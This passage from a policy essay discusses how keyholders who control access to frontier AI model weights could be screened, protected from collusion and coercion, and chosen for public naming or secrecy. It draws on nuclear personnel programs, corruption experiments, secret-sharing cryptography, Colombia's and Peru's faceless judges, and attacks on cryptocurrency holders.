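People often cite the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov as an example of the opposite outcome. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had no contact with Moscow. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire it, and Arkhipov alone refused.

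Accounts of the incident conflict. Vadim Orlov, who was on board the submarine, recalled that the captain angrily ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, but calmed down and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and another officer. The commander of another submarine on the mission doubted that the captain had given such an order. Arkhipov's own account places the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired their guns.

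We therefore can't be certain that Arkhipov's refusal prevented a nuclear attack. He was chief of staff of the whole submarine brigade and didn't depend on the captain as the crew did. If he restrained the captain, his position probably helped, but a single disputed case is weak evidence for choosing keyholders from outside the chain of command.

### What keyholders can borrow

The nuclear program's checks on debt and coercion would work for keyholders with few changes. Certifying officials look for unpaid debts, unexplained wealth, and secrets that could be used for blackmail. They can be lenient about debts caused by illness or job loss, and about problems the person has since resolved. Similar leniency would make sense for keyholders, since someone who has disclosed a debt and is repaying it may be safer than someone with a clean record who is hiding something.

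The checks should also cover pressure from the company's own leadership. A keyholder might, for example, have borrowed heavily against company shares or be working in the United States on an H-1B visa. Workers on that visa usually have up to 60 days after losing their job to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. A conventional security check would look for ties to a foreign government and might miss both problems.

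Screeners should assess each candidate's foreign ties individually. A keyholder whose parents live within reach of a hostile security service is easier to threaten, but excluding everyone born abroad would rule out many of the best AI researchers. Choosing keyholders from several countries, as ICANN does, also makes it harder for any one government to coerce a quorum.

Monitoring is harder to copy because superiors see missile officers at work, while an outside keyholder may meet the rest of the panel four times a year. The nuclear manual provides for people whom nobody observes routinely through extra interviews, credit checks and contact with other employers. A yearly interview and credit check, with a full background investigation every five years, would be a reasonable minimum for keyholders. Routine access to medical records seems excessive for people who may handle a dozen requests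 a year, and could put off good candidates.

Mutual observation is most useful when a keyholder uses a share. A witness from another constituency could confirm what the keyholder's device displays and whether the keyholder follows the procedure. The witness needs enough training to recognise a wrong step, as the Air Force requires.

Drills should resemble real requests and happen at least quarterly. The cheating scandal at Malmstrom Air Force Base shows the danger of ranking people by their scores. The Air Force responded by grading written tests only as pass or fail and giving more weight to performance in the field. Keyholders' results should go to the outside auditor who runs the drills, not to leadership, which could use a poor score as a pretext for removing a keyholder.

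Keyholders also need a right to step aside without penalty. GAO found that the nuclear program encouraged people to step aside when stress or illness might affect their judgment, and that removal from duty was not a punishment. A keyholder should be able to withdraw for up to 90 days on full pay without giving leadership a reason. As with a suspension, the quorum should stay the same.

In a 4-of-7 scheme, the chance of lockout rises from about 2 percent with two keyholders away to about 19 percent with three, assuming each remaining keyholder has an independent 5 percent chance of being unavailable. An alternate chosen in advance should therefore receive a working share before a third keyholder steps aside.

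### Who should do the screening

Leadership can easily use screening to exclude independent-minded people, because most of the candidates that screening rejects are likely to be honest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are compromised, and the screening rejects 80 percent of them along with 10 percent of honest candidates. It turns away 8 compromised people and 99 honest ones. If leadership rejected a few of those 99 for criticising the chief executive, nobody looking at the totals would notice.

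Investigators look for debts, affairs and illnesses to prevent blackmail, but the screening file they compile could itself be used for blackmail. The nuclear program limits this risk in one situation. When someone has confidentially reported being sexually assaulted, a medical official can recommend suspending them without telling the commander about the assault.

| Screener | Main advantage | Main danger |
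|---|---|---|
| The company | Its security team knows the threats and can start immediately | Leadership can reject independent candidates and learn their secrets |
| A government clearance authority | It can search police and intelligence records | The government gains influence over the panel, and few foreigners can qualify |
| The panel itself | Its members see how colleagues behave and don't work for leadership, if appointed well | Friends overlook problems, and a captured majority can exclude the rest |

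The company is the worst choice to screen keyholders if they are supposed to restrain its leadership. Its security team should still pass on warnings to whoever does the screening, such as evidence that a foreign intelligence service has approached a candidate. The candidate should normally be able to see and answer these warnings, unless showing them would expose a source.

A government authority would probably be best at finding spies. But a company can't freely obtain American clearances for its keyholders, because a government agency has to sponsor them and noncitizens can't normally hold them. Governments can also abuse their power to revoke clearances. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the revocation of any clearance held by Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had contradicted the president's claims about the 2020 election. American courts rarely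 reconsider the merits of such decisions. A keyholder's existing clearance is useful evidence, but losing it should lead to a review, whereas in the nuclear program it forces removal.

Keyholders may notice early that a colleague has become erratic or frightened, but what happened at Bangor and Malmstrom suggests that they often won't report it. The panel also can't search official records by itself, so it shouldn't be the only safeguard.

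It would be better for the outside body that runs the search for keyholders to hire a professional investigator to screen candidates against published criteria. The investigator would take information from all three sources, keep the file, and tell the company only whether the candidate passed. Rejected candidates could appeal to the arbitrators who decide on removals. "Loss of confidence" and "poor attitude" should not be grounds for rejection, because either could describe someone who asks awkward questions.

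The selection process should also test whether candidates will question a request. An interviewer could present one that appears to come from the chief executive and gives a persuasive reason but lacks a required authorisation. Passing proves little, since candidates know they are being watched, but a candidate who overlooks the omission or is too polite to mention it shouldn't get a key share.

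## Guarding against collusion among keyholders

Screening examines keyholders individually, but people who each pass it can still agree to misuse their shares together. Such collusion can start in three ways. Company leaders may bribe or persuade a quorum of keyholders. Keyholders may form their own faction to sell access or to withhold their shares until the company gives them something. Keyholders who have worked together for years may also stop questioning one another, without anyone proposing a deal.

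Collusion is most dangerous when the company's leadership approaches the keyholders, because leadership already has the encrypted weights. A faction of keyholders can recover only the key, so it would need someone inside the company to supply the encrypted weights, though it could block access without help. Unspoken agreement is the hardest form of collusion to punish because there may be no moment when anyone clearly broke a rule.

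### The price of a quorum

In the working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the economist Jean Tirole explained why overseers collude with the people they oversee. In one example, an engineer samples a worker's output and reports faulty pieces to the owner. If the owner could see every payment, a fixed salary would be enough to get honest reports, because the engineer would gain nothing by lying. But when payments can be hidden, a worker who loses pay for each reported fault can pay the engineer to report fewer, and both benefit if the worker gains more than the engineer's silence costs. In the extreme case, the engineer's reports become worthless to the owner.

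Colluders can reward each other with something other than money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French tobacco monopoly and found that foremen usually sided with their workers.

Suppose a quorum of four keyholders could release the weights, and each would lose $3 million in fees and deposits if the company discovered a plot. A keyholder who expects a 30 percent chance of discovery would need a bribe of at least $900,000 to break even, so bribing all four would cost $3.6 million if none had scruples. A buyer who valued the weights at $1 billion could pay more than 270 times as much. Deterring that buyer with money alone would require each keyholder to risk losing about $833 million, which hardly anyone has.

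Higher salaries have the same limit, since a keyholder can't lose more than the job was worth. Fines and salaries can therefore prevent small abuses, but they are weak protection for something as valuable as frontier model weights. Prison is harder to offset with a bribe, provided the law makes the misuse a crime. None of this deters a keyholder whom leadership has sincerely persuaded, because that person doesn't need a bribe. Other defences have to make plots harder to arrange or make conspirators less able to trust one another.

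### Experiments on shared lies

People may also lie more readily when a partner benefits too. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) tested this in Germany with pairs who rolled dice in private. The first player reported a number, and the second saw it before rolling and reporting their own. If the numbers matched, each player received that many euros. Otherwise, neither received anything. In each version of the game, 20 pairs played 20 rounds each.

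Honest players would have matched 16.7 percent of the time, but the pairs reported matches in 81.5 percent of rounds. People who played both roles alone reported matches in 55 percent. When the second player received a fixed €1, reported matches fell to about 42 percent. Fixing the first player's pay instead had nearly the same effect, even though the second player decided whether the numbers matched.

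Lying also spread within pairs. Five first players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other 15 second players did so. Weisel and Shalvi interpret a blatant lie by one player as an invitation for the other to join in.

A second experiment in Britain produced similar results, and doubling the payments made no difference. The experiment supports paying keyholders a fixed fee, but it suggests that a fee alone isn't enough, since players with nothing to gain still lied to help their partners. It can't show how people would behave when the stakes are a billion dollars and a possible prison sentence, because the most anyone could win in a round was £12, nobody could catch the liars, and the money came only from the research budget.

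### Does rotation reduce bribery?

Tirole argued that long relationships help people enforce secret deals, because each can reward or punish the other later. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the usual remedy, rotating staff, in an experiment at the University of Bonn. In each of 30 rounds, one player could offer a payment to another, who played an official and then chose between two options. The harmful option gave the briber 20 extra talers, the game's currency, but cost the official 6 and each of the 16 other participants 3. Every accepted payment carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing.

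When the same pairs stayed together throughout, the average offer was 2.93 talers and officials chose the harmful option 43.3 percent of the time. When the software formed new pairs at random each round, the average offer fell to 1.65 talers and harmful choices fell to 14.3 percent. Bribers could no longer reward a helpful official in the next round, and officials were less likely to return a favour. The fixed-pair data came from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, so the comparison is slightly weaker than if both groups had played at the same time. The game also left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as the need for training and the loss of experience.

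Later experiments broadly agree but add complications:

- Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation didn't reduce the share of firms offering bribes, although officials accepted fewer.
- Bühren, in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours under rotation, but that bribe-giving fell significantly only in Germany.
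- Shen, Betz and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors*, used a game in which a firm, a verifier and an official had to collude. Reporting became more honest only when all the relationships changed. The versions with partial rotation had fewer participants, though, so they could have missed a small effect.

There is little evidence on staff rotation from real workplaces. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review by an anti-corruption research centre, mentions a customs office in Moldova that collected more revenue in a week than in the previous month after 80 percent of its staff changed. In Serbia, by contrast, corrupt networks quickly adapted to new border crossings. According to the review, corrupt superiors can also use transfers to punish subordinates who resist them, so leadership shouldn't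 control the rotation of keyholders.

### Strangers and random draws

The simplest precaution is to choose keyholders who don't already know one another. Besides each person's ties to leadership, an assessor should check the ties between keyholders, which for seven people means 21 pairs. Shared employers, shared donors and long friendships matter most. Strangers will be hard to find in a field as small as AI safety, and choosing them offers only partial protection, because strangers can collude too. Abbink points to bribery over the choice of Olympic host cities, where the two sides had no dealings beyond a single decision.

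Drawing keyholders at random adds more protection. Suppose leadership has captured four keyholders. On a fixed panel of seven with a quorum of four, they are enough to form a quorum. If each request instead goes to seven people drawn from a pool of 21, leadership controls a quorum only if the draw includes all four. That happens in 680 of the 116,280 possible panels, or about 0.6 percent. Leadership would have to capture 11 of the 21 to have a better than even chance of controlling a quorum.

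Most of this protection disappears if leadership can keep submitting a refused request to new panels. Twelve draws would raise the chance from 0.6 percent to about 7 percent, so a refused request should go back to the same panel.

Random draws also provide the main benefit of rotation without shortening anyone's term. On a fixed panel with staggered seven-year terms, two keyholders may work together for six years. In the pool of 21, any two people would sit together on one request in ten. The keyholders' advisers should change as well, given what Shen and colleagues found about partial rotation. A panel that always follows the same adviser is only as hard to capture as that adviser, so each constituency should have its own adviser, each from a different employer.

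The draw should take place after a request arrives, in front of an outside auditor, because a schedule prepared in advance can be stolen or sold. U4 describes a secretary in Mexico's customs service who sold a secret rotation schedule to organised criminals.

The access system must also enforce the draw. Under ordinary secret sharing with a threshold of four, any four of the 21 keyholders could combine their shares to reconstruct the key, even if they had not been drawn. To prevent this, the company could split the key into two parts. The pool would hold shares of one part, and a tamper-resistant device outside leadership's control would release the other only after four members of the drawn panel approved.

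A pool of 21 means three times as many people to screen, pay and protect from spies, and each will have less practice than a member of a fixed panel. The larger pool seems worthwhile for a version of the model without safeguards, but excessive for routine access.

### Rewarding the first to report

A plot among keyholders stays secret only if no participant reports it. If each of five conspirators independently has a 20 percent chance of reporting it, the probability that it stays secret is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If a reward raised each conspirator's chance of reporting to 40 percent, that probability would fall to about 8 percent.

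Rewarding only the first person to report a conspiracy gives each conspirator a reason to fear that another will report first. The US Department of Justice uses the same idea against price-fixing by offering immunity to the first cartel member who comes forward and meets its conditions.

The calculation is optimistic because plotters choose their partners. If leadership approached five people who each had only a 5 percent chance of reporting, the plot would stay secret 77 percent of the time. Immunity matters as well as money, because people who report a plot they joined incriminate themselves, as most of the officers at Malmstrom would have.

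A workable scheme would need several rules:

- An outside agent holds the money, perhaps $50 million, and an outside body receives the reports, since leadership may be the party accused.
- The largest reward goes to someone who reports before the weights are unlocked, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.
- Whoever started the plot gets no reward. Otherwise a keyholder could recruit colleagues in order to expose them.
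- Keyholders must report every private offer, even one they refuse. The auditor occasionally makes false offers, so that someone with a real one can't be sure it isn't a test.

A state could pay keyholders more to collude than any company could afford to pay them for reporting the plot. Even so, the state would need to find four or five keyholders who each trusted the others to turn down a large reward and immunity for reporting it.

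### What cryptography adds

Ordinary secret sharing leaves no evidence of who leaked a share. Cryptographers have developed several ways to change this, each with its own assumptions.

Traceable secret sharing addresses the threat of keyholders selling their shares when they are too few to form a quorum. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) describes sellers who package their shares in a "reconstruction box", a program that outputs the secret once the buyer adds enough further shares. An investigator who obtains the box can test it with false shares.

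In the small example from the start of this reference, any two of the shares 8, 0 and 3 recovered the secret, 5, by arithmetic modulo 11. Suppose a box contains one stolen share, and the investigator enters a false second share, 1 instead of 0. A box with the first keyholder's share draws a line through 8 and 1 and outputs 4, while a box with the third keyholder's share outputs 8, so the investigator can tell from the output whose share leaked.

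Practical schemes must also handle boxes designed to resist such tests. Goyal and colleagues show that it is easy to build boxes that defeat the tracing guarantees of all earlier schemes, and they propose stronger ones. Farràs and Guiot (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, remove the need for strong cryptographic assumptions in one setting, but prove that a form of tracing is impossible when the box can store earlier queries. Existing schemes also assume that the shares were issued correctly, according to Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025). If everyone can verify the shares, however, a box can use the same check to reject the investigator's false shares, a problem that *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) calls the "Provenance Paradox".

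In *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem note that a quorum of keyholders can ordinarily sell a working decryption key that reveals nothing about the sellers, and they propose ways to trace such keys. The larger gap for AI companies is that a quorum could instead unlock the weights and sell those, leaving no key to trace.

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme to deter collusion by a full quorum of keyholders. Recovering the secret requires a huge number of calculations that one machine can do quickly, but that several machines can't feasibly do together while hiding their data from one another. At least one conspirator therefore ends up with proof of the illegal reconstruction that can be used against another. That conspirator can send the proof to a judge, such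 as a smart contract on a blockchain, which confiscates the guilty party's deposit. Nobody can fabricate a proof against an honest keyholder, even if all the others conspire.

This scheme would work well with a reward for reporting, because the informer would have evidence. It fails if one person controls a quorum of shares, which could happen if leadership captured four keyholders and they handed theirs over. According to the IACR (2025) announcement of a follow-up paper, the guarantee similarly holds only if there is no large coalition of people who trust one another. The scheme also suits secrets that nobody should open before a set date. A company that unlocks its weights regularly would probably have to re-encrypt them and issue new shares each time.

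*Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs*, by Chiang, David and colleagues, describes a scheme which guarantees that at least one member of a rogue quorum obtains a proof that decryption took place. The proof needn't show who took part, and the scheme relies on the same assumption about calculations that groups can't split. In another version, designed for a single key owner, decryption is impossible until a signed record appears on a public ledger. This version is attractive for model weights because it can expose decryption without a conspirator coming forward, though it requires a trustworthy ledger and someone to watch it. Chiang and colleagues expect that extending it to a group of keyholders would be resource-intensive.

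The most practical option may be a signature that records who approved a request. Boneh and colleagues report in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that financial firms already widely use accountable threshold signatures, in which each signature identifies the quorum that produced it. For model weights, the hardware would have to refuse to run anything without such a signature, and there would have to be no other way to get the key. The record would also be misleading if keyholders let someone else sign for them, as happened at Ronin.

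A briber can use a record of approvals to check whether each keyholder did what they were paid to do. Secret ballots make votes harder to buy because the buyer cannot check how anyone voted. The company could encrypt the list of approvers so that only the outside auditor can open it, and only during an investigation.

### Deliberating without colluding

Keyholders who judge requests need to hear one another's doubts, but meeting to discuss them also helps build the trust they would need to collude. This conflict is more serious for some types of panel than for others.

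| Design | Contact between keyholders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural keyholders | None. Each checks the request alone and sends questions to the outside auditor. | Nobody learns that a colleague has noticed something odd, unless the auditor passes it on |
| Fixed judging panel | Each member writes an opinion first. They then hold one recorded meeting with an outside witness and decide separately. | Members still get to know one another over several years |
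| Judging panel drawn for each request | Members meet in the same way and disband after the decision. | Members have little experience of working together |
| Separate constituencies | Each group meets alone and sends the others its written reasons. | A group may act as a bloc, and questions take longer to answer |

Procedural keyholders lose little by being kept separate from one another, so they should be. For dangerous requests, the best compromise seems to be a panel newly drawn for each one, with members from every constituency. The members can argue freely about the request, and they have little reason to expect that the same people will be able to repay a favour next time.

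No design can prevent private conversations. Keyholders could agree to disclose any contact with one another or with leadership about a pending request. An undisclosed call would then be a breach in itself, which an investigator could prove more easily than a secret bargain. Ordinary friendship shouldn't count as a breach, but two keyholders who become close should tell the outside body that draws the panels, so that it can stop placing them together.

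## Deciding whether keyholders are named in public

A company can publish its keyholders' names, as ICANN does for the root key, or keep them secret. Publishing them helps outsiders notice a captured keyholder, but it also tells spies and criminals whom to approach.

### The two arguments

The argument for publishing names has four premises:

1. A keyholder protects the public only if they are independent of leadership.
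2. Journalists, rivals and former colleagues may know of ties that an assessor missed, but can point them out only if they know who the keyholder is.
3. A named keyholder risks their reputation by approving something harmful.
4. Leadership can't quietly replace someone whose name is public.

The second premise has good support. When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, readers questioned him about an exit agreement he hadn't mentioned. The third is weaker, because outsiders can't judge a keyholder whose decisions stay secret, and publishing each vote would help bribers. The fourth is true but limited. The independent directors on the Ben & Jerry's board were publicly known and still lost their seats.

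The argument for secrecy also has four:

1. Anyone who wants to bribe or threaten a keyholder must first find out who they are.
2. The company can prevent this.
3. An attacker who can't identify the keyholders will give up or have to try something harder.
4. The harm this prevents is greater than the harm from losing public scrutiny.

The first premise is mostly right, although hackers who corrupt the keyholders' software, as at Bybit, may not need their names. The second is doubtful for the most dangerous attackers, since a foreign intelligence service could steal the list of names. Secrecy probably works best against criminals with fewer resources. Colombia and Peru tested secrecy against criminals by hiding the identities of judges.

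### Colombia's faceless judges

Colombia had a strong reason to try keeping judges' identities secret. *Concealing Justices or Concealing Injustice* (Pahl, 1993) cites a study that counted 515 cases of violence against judges and lawyers from 1979 to 1991, including 329 murders or attempted murders. About 1,600 of the country's roughly 4,500 judges had received threats against themselves or their families.

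By the early 1990s, 82 anonymous judges were handling drug trafficking, terrorism and similar crimes in special courts. They communicated in writing or through voice distorters from behind mirrors, and put a number instead of a name on their decisions. Threats against judges fell by 80 percent, and the estimated conviction rate was about 70 percent, compared with 10 percent in ordinary courts.

Secrecy doesn't fully explain either change. Pahl argues that a ban on extraditing Colombians and a new constitution that included leftist groups did as much to reduce the violence as secrecy did. The special courts also denied bail and stopped defence lawyers from questioning secret witnesses, which made convictions easier. Human rights advocates told Pahl that the courts had convicted student protesters and peasants for legitimate protest.

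The secrecy also failed to protect Myriam Rocío Vélez, a faceless judge whom gunmen killed along with three bodyguards near her home in Medellín in September 1992. The Christian Science Monitor's *Colombians Worry About Narco-Terrorism's Return* reported that officials believed she was about to convict the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar of murder. The Independent's *Judge murdered* (1992) reported that she was the third judge in that case to be killed. Yet in 1999 Colombia's chief prosecutor said that nobody had murdered a faceless judge since 1991, according to the Seattle Post-Intelligencer's *Colombia's 'Faceless Judges' Fear Revenge As Names Go Public* (1999).

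In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Faceless' Justice in Drug War Faces Scrutiny in Colombia*, the national director of prosecutors said that anonymity made judges much harder to reach. A human rights lawyer replied, "Everyone knows who the judges are." Both could be partly right, because anonymity might protect a judge from a local gang but not from a cartel. The article also describes an anonymous judge who sentenced two leaders of the Cali cartel to only 10 and 12 years. Many people suspected a bribe or a threat, but the public couldn't investigate without knowing who the judge was, and an honest judge couldn't have cleared their name.

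Of the 240 attacks with a known perpetrator or cause, Pahl's study linked 48 to state agents, including soldiers and police. Secrecy could do little about this danger because the state also ran the system that kept the judges' names secret.

### Peru and the Castillo Petruzzi ruling

Peru introduced faceless courts in 1992, during its war with the Shining Path guerrillas. Revealing a judge's identity carried five to seven years in prison. A United Nations expert who examined the system reported that the microphones used to disguise judges' voices sometimes worked so badly that defendants couldn't understand the judge.

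Judges told the expert that their identities were easy to discover, especially in small towns, and that they didn't feel protected. Terrorists hadn't targeted judges between 1992 and 1997, so the expert concluded the secrecy was unnecessary. The fact that judges weren't targeted could also mean the secrecy had worked, but the judges' doubts make this less likely.

Human Rights Watch's *The Two Faces of Justice* (1995) found that in some jurisdictions up to 40 percent of the people tried by faceless courts were eventually found innocent, often after months or years in prison. It also found that the government could appoint and dismiss most of these judges at will. Anonymity therefore hid the judges from defendants but didn't protect them from government punishment for an acquittal. Keeping keyholders' names from the public but not from leadership would have the same fault.

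In 1993, Peru arrested four Chileans, and military courts convicted them of treason under judges whose identities were hidden. Their lawyers first saw the case file the day before the initial judgment, and only briefly. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held unanimously in *Case of Castillo-Petruzzi et al. v. Peru* (1999) that Peru had violated the right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal.

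The Inter-American Court of Human Rights based its ruling mainly on the military's role. The armed forces were both fighting the insurgents and prosecuting people accused of helping them, and a minister appointed the highest military judges. The court added that defendants couldn't assess the competence of a judge they couldn't identify, and that these judges couldn't legally withdraw from a case. The ruling is evidence against secret judges, but it leaves open whether a fairer court could use them.

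A chief executive who asks for a model has less right to know who decides than a defendant facing life in prison. But keyholders can still have conflicts of interest, and someone must be able to raise them. If the names are secret, an outside body that knows them should hear objections, and keyholders should be free to withdraw from deciding a request.

### Keeping names from leadership

Secrecy protects keyholders from leadership only if leadership doesn't know who they are either. That is hard because the company normally pays them, delivers their requests and runs the computers on which staff keyholders work. An outside agent could handle payments and messages, but leadership could still easily guess who the keyholders are if there are few candidates. If three of five trustees hold key shares, a leader who picks a trustee at random has a 60 percent chance of finding a keyholder.

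A secret list of keyholders also becomes more likely to leak over time. Suppose 15 people know the list, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of revealing it in any year. Over a seven-year term, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁵, or about 88 percent. If only three people know the list, the chance is still about 35 percent.

If keyholders' names leaked, the company's leadership would probably be among the first to learn them, because it employs many of the people who might hear them. The public might never find out. A keyholder would then face private pressure from leadership with no outsider watching for it. Companies should therefore assume that leadership will learn the names, and rely on secure terms and pay to protect keyholders from that pressure.

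Confidentiality rules can also silence people who have something to report, as OpenAI's old exit agreements could. A keyholder should always be free to identify themselves and report pressure, though not to name colleagues or reveal security details.

### The Zcash ceremony

The cryptocurrency Zcash is a more successful example of a hidden identity. Its launch in 2016 required a secret key that would have let anyone who kept it counterfeit coins. *Edward Snowden says he's the mystery man* (Locke, 2022) explains that six people each held a piece of the key and promised to destroy it. If even one of them did, nobody could misuse the key.

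One participant used the false name John Dobbertin. About six years later, in 2022, Edward Snowden revealed that he was Dobbertin. Snowden had leaked secrets of the US National Security Agency and later received asylum in Russia.

The pseudonym did little harm to public trust because the scheme needed only one honest participant, so anyone who trusted one of the named participants could ignore Dobbertin. A quorum scheme needs more than one honest keyholder. In the earlier 4-of-7 example, leadership had a 0.27 percent chance of capturing a quorum. If one unnamed keyholder is secretly leadership's ally, leadership needs only three of the other six, and the chance rises to about 1.6 percent. The Zcash participants also had nothing left to hand over after destroying their pieces, while a keyholder for AI weights may hold a share for years.

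### Attacks on people who control digital currency

People known to control cryptocurrency face some of the same threats as named keyholders. David Balland co-founded Ledger, which makes devices that store cryptocurrency keys. In January 2025, kidnappers took him and his wife from their home in central France and held them separately. *French military police rescue co-founder of €1.3bn crypto startup Ledger* (Hogg, 2025) reports that the kidnappers demanded a ransom from another co-founder, whom they could pressure without capturing. Part of the ransom was paid, but the authorities recovered almost all of that money. *Police arrest suspect in Ledger founder kidnapping case* (DL News) reports that the kidnappers cut off one of Balland's fingers and demanded $11.5 million.

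Attackers also target relatives. Fortune (2025) describes how kidnappers took a cryptocurrency millionaire's father from a Paris street in May 2025, cut off one of his fingers and sent his son a video. In Colombia, someone murdered the father of a "faceless" (anonymous) judge after she had fled the country. Hiding a keyholder's name protects their family only until someone discovers who the keyholder is.

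Jameson Lopp, a security engineer, keeps a public list of physical attacks on cryptocurrency owners. It contains roughly 70 for 2025, up from about 40 in 2024. The list depends largely on public reports, so it misses victims who stayed silent, and some of the increase may come from better reporting. The list also can't show how risky being publicly known is, because nobody knows how many people attackers could have identified.

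AI keyholders are less attractive to ordinary kidnappers, because one share is worthless by itself. A state that already had the weights might still try to coerce several keyholders, and it would have more people and patience than the gangs in France.

### Making threats less useful

Defences such as a duress signal reduce what an attacker can gain by threatening a keyholder, whether or not the keyholder's name is public. The signal could be a second PIN that appears to approve a request but secretly raises an alarm and blocks the keyholder's approval. The alarm should go to an outside security team, because leadership may be behind the threat.

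A duress signal works poorly if the attacker can test the result immediately. A fixed delay solves this, because genuine and false approvals look the same until it ends. Police freed Balland the day after his kidnapping and the father in Paris after two days, so a 72-hour delay would have lasted longer than either man was held. Delays suit requests for a model without safeguards, but would be a nuisance for routine access. They are also less useful against threats that don't require holding anyone, such as sending a keyholder a photograph of their child at school.

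Keyholders should live in different places and avoid travelling together. If an attacker had an independent 50 percent chance of coercing each person without raising an alarm, the chance of coercing four would be about 6 percent. A keyholder could store their share in a vault that opens only during business hours and requires a second person, so that an attacker could not get the share by attacking them at home.

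The company should publicise the delay, the quorum and the vaults, even if it keeps the keyholders' names secret. Someone who doesn't know that kidnapping one keyholder won't get them the weights may still try it.

### Between publication and secrecy

A court or outside auditor could hold the list of names and check each person's independence. This would allow some scrutiny without telling criminals whom to approach, but the public would have to trust a single checker, which would need the same safeguards against leadership as an outside custodian.

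Names could also become public when a term ends. Keyholders would know that journalists would eventually examine their record, but a captured keyholder could serve for seven years before anyone outside noticed. Former keyholders might face revenge. When Colombia ended its faceless courts in 1999, one judge said he most feared the young contract killers he had jailed.

Colombia's solution was to name the 57 judges but not reveal which cases each had handled. Keyholders could similarly belong to a public pool, with the names of those on duty kept secret. If seven of a pool of 21 are on duty, an attacker who wants four of them, and can't tell who they are, must approach 11 people on average. If each person has an independent 20 percent chance of reporting an approach, the chance that nobody reports is 41 percent after four approaches but only about 9 percent after 11.

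Finally, a company could publish the constituencies and how each chooses its keyholders, without naming the individuals. This keeps keyholders anonymous reasonably well if they are three of 3,000 employees, but badly if they are three of five trustees. It also prevents the public from checking whether the three employees are the chief executive's friends.

### Which keyholders to name

The choice should depend on how much the public needs to know about the person, and how much protection secrecy can really offer them.

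| Keyholder | Greater danger | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Directors and trustees | Secrecy, because their positions are already public | Their names and the fact that they hold shares |
| Outside judging keyholders | Secrecy, because their judgment and independence are the main reason to choose them | Their names from the day of appointment, but not who is on duty |
| Staff keyholders | Exposure, because they are easy to find and rarely have personal security | How many there are and how they were chosen, with names after their terms if they agree |
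| Procedural keyholders at an outside custodian | Exposure, because the public needs to trust the procedure more than the person | The organisation, its owners and its funders |

Staff keyholders are the hardest case because leadership will probably discover who they are. Secrecy therefore mainly protects them from outsiders. The outside auditor should know their names from the start and watch for sudden transfers or poor performance reviews that might be retaliation.

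Some judging keyholders will have a good reason to stay anonymous, such as having parents who live under a hostile government. An outside body should decide on these exceptions, since the company's leadership could use them to hide an ally. The company should also keep the number of unnamed keyholders below a quorum. If at most three keyholders are unnamed in a 4-of-7 scheme, nobody can unlock the model without the agreement of at least one publicly named keyholder.
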